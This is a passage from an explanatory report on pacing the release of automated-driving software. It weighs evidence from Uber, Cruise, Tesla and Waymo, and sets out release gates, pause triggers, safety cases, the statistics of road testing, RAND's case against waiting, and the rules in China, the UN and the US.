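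These numbers are invented, but a company could estimate its own from past updates. It should also allow for the chance that the fix won't work, as NHTSA suspects in Waymo's case. A failed fix can do extra harm if people stop taking precautions because they think the problem is solved.

### Other explanations for the harm

The cases differ in how well they support each part of Shladover's argument:

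| Company | Pressure to go faster | Weakened or missing safeguards | Contribution to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Some evidence, since using one operator allowed more cars | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |
| Cruise | Asserted by Shladover, but outside the lawyers' inquiry | No chief safety officer, and a refusal to ground the fleet | Software fault caused the dragging, but its link to haste is unknown |
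| Tesla | Strong evidence of ambition, in public promises | Strong evidence, but apparently by choice | Some evidence, as in Brown's crash |
| Waymo | Rapid growth | Unknown while the query continues | Violations near children |

Poor management explains many of the same facts. Uber had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in the field. It had a drug-testing policy but never tested the operator in Tempe, even after the crash. The board ruled out operator impairment as a factor, but the lapse shows how loosely Uber enforced its rules. A company with no launch date could be just as lax. After the crash, Uber created a safety department, restored the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. It also cut its road testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Because Uber slowed down and improved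 its management at the same time, what happened next cannot show which change mattered more.

Pressure to release quickly may also lead managers to stop watching videos or cut staff, so haste could make systems less safe by making management worse. To separate the effects of speed and management, researchers would need to find well-managed companies that release quickly and badly managed ones that release slowly.

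Differences in mileage are another possible explanation. If two companies' cars each injure someone once every five million miles, a company that drives 50 million miles a year will injure about ten people a year, while one that drives a million miles a year will injure someone about every five years. The larger company will look reckless even though its cars are equally safe. Outsiders can correct for this for Waymo, which publishes its mileage, but they could not do so reliably for Cruise.

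More reporting also makes automated cars look worse. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report many crashes that a human driver might never report. School districts have counted Waymo's violations for passing stopped buses, but those counts are little help in judging whether Waymos do this more often than human drivers on the same streets. More reporting can explain a rise in recorded incidents, but it doesn't explain Herzberg's death or the dragging in San Francisco.

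Investigators also examined these cases because something had gone wrong. A company that released software quickly and hurt nobody would not get a long federal report, and neither would one that moved so slowly that few people encountered its cars. Studying only failures cannot show how often fast companies fail, or whether slow ones fail less.

The evidence shows that a push for more driving can contribute to a death, which is a narrower claim than Shladover's. Uber removed safeguards from software it knew was immature, partly so that it could test more cars, and a person died in circumstances where those safeguards might have saved her. The case does not establish that speed and safety are incompatible, or that the same managers would have built a safe system if they had taken longer.

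A stronger test would follow many software releases, including those that caused no trouble. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise required the company to report some of the necessary data every 90 days, including its mileage by postcode, its significant software updates and its cars' known traffic violations. With similar records from every company, plus the time each spent testing its updates, researchers could check whether violations rise more after hurried updates than after those tested for longer. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, less than three months after the settlement, so Cruise had little time to produce such a record.

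## Setting the pace of release

Companies and regulators have to decide when each version of driving software is ready for the road, even though nobody has yet separated the effects of haste from those of bad management. Telling a company to slow down doesn't settle this, because it could spend years on an update and then send it to every customer overnight.

### Speed and pace

In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) distinguish speed from pace. Speed is how much software a team produces per unit of time, and pace is how that speed is distributed over time. Deliberate pacing means choosing when work proceeds and when it waits, so that people can understand a decision while they can still change it.

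Reichel and colleagues write about AI agents that produce software of any kind, and they do not discuss cars. When programmers wrote all the code themselves, writing it gave them time to think. An agent can choose a software library and build a dozen components on it before anyone reviews the choice, and changing it then means redoing the work. Pauses also take up people's attention, and a reviewer who steps in too early may not know enough to decide anything. Reichel and colleagues base their proposal on 20 publications about slowing down, 12 of them from outside academia, and have not yet tested whether pauses lead to better software.

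The distinction is still useful for cars. A company that finishes 12 changes a year can release one every month, or release four at a time after four months of testing. Its speed is the same either way. Larger batches get longer tests, but if a new fault appears, engineers have four possible causes to check instead of one. Pauses are most valuable just before steps that are dangerous or hard to reverse, such as removing the safety driver, entering a new city or updating every car at once.

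### Who opens each gate

Shladover argued in Scientific American that there was not yet enough data to set precise limits on how automated cars must perform. In the meantime, he wanted regulators to impose four basic requirements on developers and fleet operators:

- They must prevent the system from operating anywhere they have not shown it to be safe.
- They must report every crash and near miss, as well as violent manoeuvres and human takeovers.
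- They must run a safety management system that outsiders audit and the government regulates.
- They must write a safety case, which a state or federal regulator reviews and approves before deployment.

A release procedure based on these requirements could have four gates:

| Before the company can | It must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Test on public roads with safety drivers | A limited operational design domain, good results in simulation and on a track, and a system for monitoring the drivers | The company's chief safety officer, then the regulator through a test permit |
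| Run a small fleet without drivers | A safety case that includes results from the supervised tests | An independent assessor reviews the case and the regulator approves it |
| Add many vehicles or a new area | Acceptable crash and near-miss rates, enough remote staff and a working line for emergency crews | The regulator, after consulting the local emergency services |
| Update the whole fleet | Tests of everything the update affects, and a trial on a few cars | The chief safety officer for minor changes, the regulator for changes to how the car drives |

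The company knows its software best but profits from releasing it, so it should not decide alone. A regulator is biased towards delay, because people will blame it for a crash but rarely for deaths that an earlier release would have prevented. The two should therefore agree on the pass mark before they see the results. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), a published discussion between four academics, the law professor William Widen complained that the driverless lorry company Aurora had not done this. Its filing to investors did not make clear whether it would wait until it was confident that its software was safer than a human driver.

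#### When to pause or go back

The company and the regulator should also agree in advance on what will stop the cars:

| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| A car may have caused a serious injury | Ground every car with the same software | Investigators know the cause, and tests show that the repair works |
| A traffic violation recurs after a repair | Keep cars away from places where it could happen | The repair passes tests based on the new violations |
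| Injury crashes exceed an agreed monthly number | Stop expanding and restore the previous version | Reviewers have examined every crash |
| Requests for help outstrip the remote staff | Take cars out of service | Waiting times are back within the limit |

Anyone on the safety staff should be able to order a pause, while a restart should need approval from both the chief safety officer and the regulator. At Cruise, two executives could overrule staff who asked about grounding the fleet.

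The monthly number needs to be set carefully. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 hours a day and has one injury crash per 305,000 hours, making it five times as safe as the average American driver. It should have about one injury crash a month. If the trigger is four crashes, chance alone will set it off in about 2% of months. If an update makes the cars only as safe as human drivers, the average will rise to about five crashes a month, and the trigger will have a 72% chance of catching the change in the first month. A trigger of three would catch it more often but cause more false alarms. Near misses are more common than injuries, so counting them as well should reveal a bad update sooner.

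Restoring the previous version also restores any fault that the update fixed. Before each update, the company should know whether the old version would still be safe to use. If it would not be safe and the update has to be withdrawn, the cars have to stop until a new version is ready.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe in Phoenix", into smaller claims that someone can check. One of them might be that the car stays behind a school bus with flashing red lights:

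| Smaller claim | Evidence | Changes that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the lights | Detection rates in rain, in low sun and from behind other vehicles | A new camera or retrained vision software |
| The car stops and waits | Simulated and track tests from every direction | A new version of the planning software |
| A remote agent cannot wrongly send it past | Agents' error rates on recorded requests with known answers | A new screen layout or new instructions to staff |

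The last column makes a safety case useful for pacing releases because engineers who retrain the vision software can see which tests they have to repeat and which results still hold.

UL 4600, an American standard first issued in 2020, sets out what the safety case for an automated vehicle should cover, rather than a driving test the car must pass. Koopman, its main technical contributor, said in the 2021 discussion that no vehicle should go into service until it meets UL 4600 and several related standards. ISO 26262 covers failures in a car's electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera dazzled by the sun. A further standard has to cover cybersecurity. The industry helped to write all of these standards, yet Koopman said that many developers would not commit to following them.

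A company can still write a persuasive safety case that omits an important hazard. Koopman's team found that a widely used vision system repeatedly failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. An average detection rate for pedestrians would have hidden this failure, and few engineers would have thought to test clothes people wear to be seen. An independent assessor should therefore look for missing hazards as well as check the listed ones.

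### How much driving counts as proof

Road tests also contribute evidence to a safety case. The 183,000 hours without an injury crash that it takes to match human drivers follow from a general rule. If crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of driving *n* hours without one is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* hours with no crash, a company can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below:

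upper limit on the crash rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

For fatal crashes, the same rule requires a much longer test:

| Human benchmark | Hours needed with no such crash | Time for a fleet driving 10,000 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| One injury crash per 61,000 hours | 183,000 | 18 days |
| One fatal crash per 3.6 million hours | 10.8 million | About 3 years |

A thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day make up such a fleet. Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation in miles in *Driving to Safety*, the 2016 RAND study that Schneier quoted. They found that showing that automated cars match the human death rate would take 275 million miles without a death. At their assumed average of 25 mph, that is 11 million hours, almost the same as the figure from Shladover's data. Their hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, would need 12.5 years.

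Even safe software can easily fail a test that requires a clean record. Software exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of getting through 183,000 hours without an injury crash. Software that is twice as safe has a 22% chance, and software that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Software can still pass after a crash, but one crash raises the requirement to about 289,000 hours, and a second raises it to about 384,000. The company has to set the rules for extending a test before it begins, because software may pass by luck if the company keeps testing until the results look good.

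Measuring a death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate close to the human one, with a margin of error of 20%, would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take their fleet about 400 years. They concluded that developers need other ways to demonstrate safety before release.

#### Why updates outrun the evidence

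All of this assumes the software stays the same. If the fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day gets an update every week, each version drives only 70,000 hours, too few to prove anything about injury crashes. The company then has to argue that some evidence from older versions still applies.

Suppose that each update preserves a fixed share of the evidence collected so far, and that the fleet has no crashes of the relevant kind. In the long run, the preserved share must be at least this large to match the human benchmarks:

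| Time between updates | Hours on each version | Share needed for injury crashes | Share needed for fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 70,000 | 62% | 99.4% |
| One month | 300,000 | None | 97% |
| Three months | 910,000 | None | 92% |
| One year | 3.65 million | None | 66% |

The company can therefore update monthly and still have good evidence about injuries, at least with a fleet this size. Even if it updated only once a year, most of its evidence about deaths would come from older versions.

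Whether 97% is believable depends on the update. A new passenger screen should not affect the evidence about driving, but retraining a neural network changes parameters throughout it and can alter its behaviour in situations nobody meant to affect. Shladover wanted driving software to include explicit safety rules as well as machine learning. A separate rule, such as a minimum following distance, could then stay the same while engineers retrain everything around it, so earlier tests of that rule would remain more useful.

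Trying an update on a few cars first can catch faults such as braking at shadows, but it can't show that serious crashes are rare. If 1% of the fleet gets the new version, those cars together drive 100 hours a day and would need five years to reach 183,000 hours.

#### What simulation can add

Engineers can test a new version in simulation by replaying thousands of hours of recorded driving and studying only the moments when it would act differently from the old one. They can also vary one dangerous event to see a range of outcomes that a single real crash cannot show. In the discussion with Koopman, the engineer Marilyn Wolf cited simulations of the Uber crash in Tempe with the Volvo's own braking system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulations and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the others.

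Simulation can also help to estimate rare crashes, if the company knows how often the situations that lead to them occur:

crash rate = rate of dangerous situations × share that end in a crash

If road data show that another car cuts in dangerously once every 500 hours, and the software crashes in 2 of 10,000 simulated cut-ins, that situation should cause one crash every 2.5 million hours. The company can estimate this without waiting millions of hours. But if the simulated sensors work better than real ones, and the true share of cut-ins that end in a crash is ten times higher, the situation would cause one crash every 250,000 hours. Engineers therefore have to check the simulator against real near misses. They also have to add up the risk from every dangerous situation, including those they haven't thought of. For example, a simulator in which nobody wears a yellow raincoat would not have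 revealed the fault that Koopman's team found.

### The case against waiting

Each gate delays the release of cars that might save lives. Kalra and David Groves, both RAND researchers, made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing automated cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios for the United States:

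| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Safety reaches 90% better | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Releasing the cars early saves about 520,000 more lives than waiting 20 years, an average of 26,000 for each year of delay. Cars that go on sale earlier have more time to replace human drivers, and they improve faster because they drive more miles. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Early release saved more lives in most of them in the short term and in all of them in the long term.

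The argument does not depend on accepting extra deaths at first, since the cars in the model are already slightly safer than human drivers when they go on sale. Critics have to justify letting people die in ordinary crashes while a regulator waits for better software. If the cars are as safe as the model assumes, this is a powerful objection to demanding near perfection.

#### What the model assumes

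RAND says its model calculates how many people would die under the user's assumptions about how fast the cars spread and improve, so the totals are not forecasts. Early release would have a smaller advantage if more driving barely improved the software, or if companies learned mostly from simulation and supervised tests. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of the automated vehicle company Nuro, and said that this had no influence on the work.

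A more practical difficulty is knowing when a car is 10% safer. By the statistical test that Kalra and Paddock used, the driving time needed to prove an improvement *d* is roughly:

hours needed ≈ (1 − d) × (1.645 ÷ d)² × average hours between human crashes

Showing that software has 10% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would take 15 million hours of driving, or four years for a fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day. Showing the same improvement in fatal crashes would take about 880 million hours, or 240 years, and the test would still have only an even chance of succeeding. If the software had 90% fewer injury crashes, 18 days would usually be enough to show that it is safer than human drivers, because it would probably have no injury crashes in that time. A regulator who wants proof from the road will therefore find a large improvement much easier to confirm than a small one. Kalra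 acknowledged in RAND's article that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

The model also compares early release with a delay of two decades for the whole industry, whereas a gate might hold up one company for six months. If that company's cars would drive 1% of American miles and are 10% safer than people, a six-month wait would lead to about 20 more deaths, based on 39,000 road deaths a year. If they are 80% safer, it would lead to about 160. Delay leads to the most deaths when it holds up the cars with the best evidence of safety, so a regulator should let those through quickly and spend its time on the others.

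#### Trust and unequal risks

Kalra and Groves recognised that a crash could set the technology back. Kalra warned that a backlash could bring the industry to a halt, and thought the right safety threshold for release probably lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Suppose releasing a car two years early carries a 20% chance of a scandal that stops the industry for ten years. The expected delay is then two years, which cancels the gain. Nobody knows the real probability, but one crash, and Cruise's handling of it, took the company's driverless cars off the road in California.

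Koopman also thought that people grant trust too quickly. An hour's smooth ride can convince a passenger, although it is almost no evidence about the safety of a system that must run for millions of hours without killing anyone. He put the required safety at 10 to 100 times that of human drivers, partly because the public would see the people the machines killed but not those they saved, and partly to leave a margin for whatever testing had missed. Waymo's cars would miss even the lower end of that range on injury crashes, because their 82% reduction makes them between five and six times as safe as the human benchmark.

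Another objection is that total deaths can fall while some groups become less safe. Automated cars could reduce deaths from 100 to 90, with deaths among people in cars falling from 80 to 60 and deaths among pedestrians rising from 20 to 30. The total would meet RAND's 10% threshold, but people who never chose to use the technology would be worse off. Koopman noted that people who use wheelchairs may be at particular risk because they rarely appear in the data that companies use to train their software. A regulator can require that no group of road users becomes less safe, though small groups will need simulation and track tests because they have too few crashes to show whether their risk has changed.

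Carmakers can also reduce the harm from human error before they release automated cars. Koopman argued in 2021 that automatic emergency braking would save more lives in the short term than automated driving, because carmakers could fit it to every new car straight away. This weakens the case for releasing unproven automated cars, but emergency braking doesn't help people who are blind or too old to drive.

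### What the rules require

Governments differ in how much they check before release and how much they leave until afterwards:

| Rules | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| China, Level 2, since 2025 | Companies submit technical details and test reports with their application for approval | Companies report crashes within 48 hours and need permits for major updates |
| China, Levels 3 and 4, from July 2027 | Companies must manage risks and test in simulation, on closed courses and on roads | Safety management continues while the cars are in use |
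| UN regulation, adopted in June 2026 | Companies need an audited safety management system and a safety case | Companies monitor performance, report it and keep driving data |
| United States, federal | Companies certify their own vehicles | The regulator collects crash reports, investigates and oversees recalls |

#### China

China has gone furthest in regulating updates. The law firm CMS's guide *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* explains a government notice of February 2025. A company must file an update, and it also needs a permit if the update changes the car's main technical parameters or its autonomous driving functions. If an update repairs a defect, the recall rules apply, and the company must stop making and selling the defective cars.

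Companies must report a crash involving driver assistance within 48 hours, or within 24 if someone is hurt or killed. Every quarter they also report how many hours and kilometres their cars drove with the assistance on. Regulators can use those totals to calculate crash rates, which outsiders cannot do for most American companies.

The following month, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a roadside pole seconds after its driver took over from the assistance system, and three people died. At a meeting in April, the industry ministry told nearly 60 representatives of carmakers that they could no longer test and improve driver assistance on customers' cars through remote updates without approval. Reuters based its account of the meeting on a transcript that one attendee confirmed (Insurance Journal, 2025). In its public statement, as SMM (2025) summarised it, the ministry was milder, telling companies to test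 fully and not to exaggerate. Companies can still seek permission, although ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025) calls the change a ban. Tesla, for example, paused a trial of its driver assistance in China while it waited for approval, according to Reuters (2025).

The ministry may also have wanted less frequent updates. Xalq Qazeti's *China puts brakes on chaos in smart driving sector* repeats a report of leaked minutes in which officials asked for fewer of them, but nobody has confirmed the minutes. Carmakers were under pressure to move fast. In February 2025, during a long price war, BYD had launched at least 21 affordable models with free "smart driving" features. An approval rule that applies to everyone can ease that pressure, because companies no longer lose customers to rivals that spend less time testing. Analysts told Reuters that the rule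 would also raise costs and slow the technology's development.

China has written a compulsory national standard, GB 44721-2026, for Level 3 and 4 automated driving. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers remote assistance as well as driving. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers of Level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over and explain the system's limits in manuals, online and on the car's displays.

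#### The UN regulation

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains why there are two. UN Regulation 185 suits countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but each country must write it into its own law.

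The benchmark is a competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average crash rate because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. If competent drivers crash half as often as the average, a company needs twice as many crash-free hours to prove that it matches them. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must also show that their virtual tests are credible, which addresses the main weakness of simulation.

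The UN's approach resembles Shladover's. A summary of the negotiations in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This lets the rules cover very different vehicles, but an authority with few experts could approve a weak safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists remote assistance, system updates and the requirements for safety cases among the topics the drafters still have to consider or improve. The rules also do not cover Level 2 systems, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* points out, although those are the systems most drivers use.

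The assessment of automated cars in use after release is also still conceptual, according to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026). To change that, CERTAIN, the European project developing measures for human-centred evaluation, is building a monitoring and reporting system.

#### The United States

US federal regulators mostly act after a vehicle's release, as with NHTSA's investigation of the Cybercab. Zoox needed an exemption in advance only because its vehicle has no manual controls. States can also require their own approval before release, as California does with its driverless permits.

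The United States supported the UN's work, and in January 2026 its delegate said the country would publish the draft global regulation for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Because the regulation can work with self-certification, adopting it would not necessarily require the government approval before release that Shladover wanted. A company could write a safety case, judge it sufficient and start selling cars, and NHTSA might not examine the safety case until after a crash.
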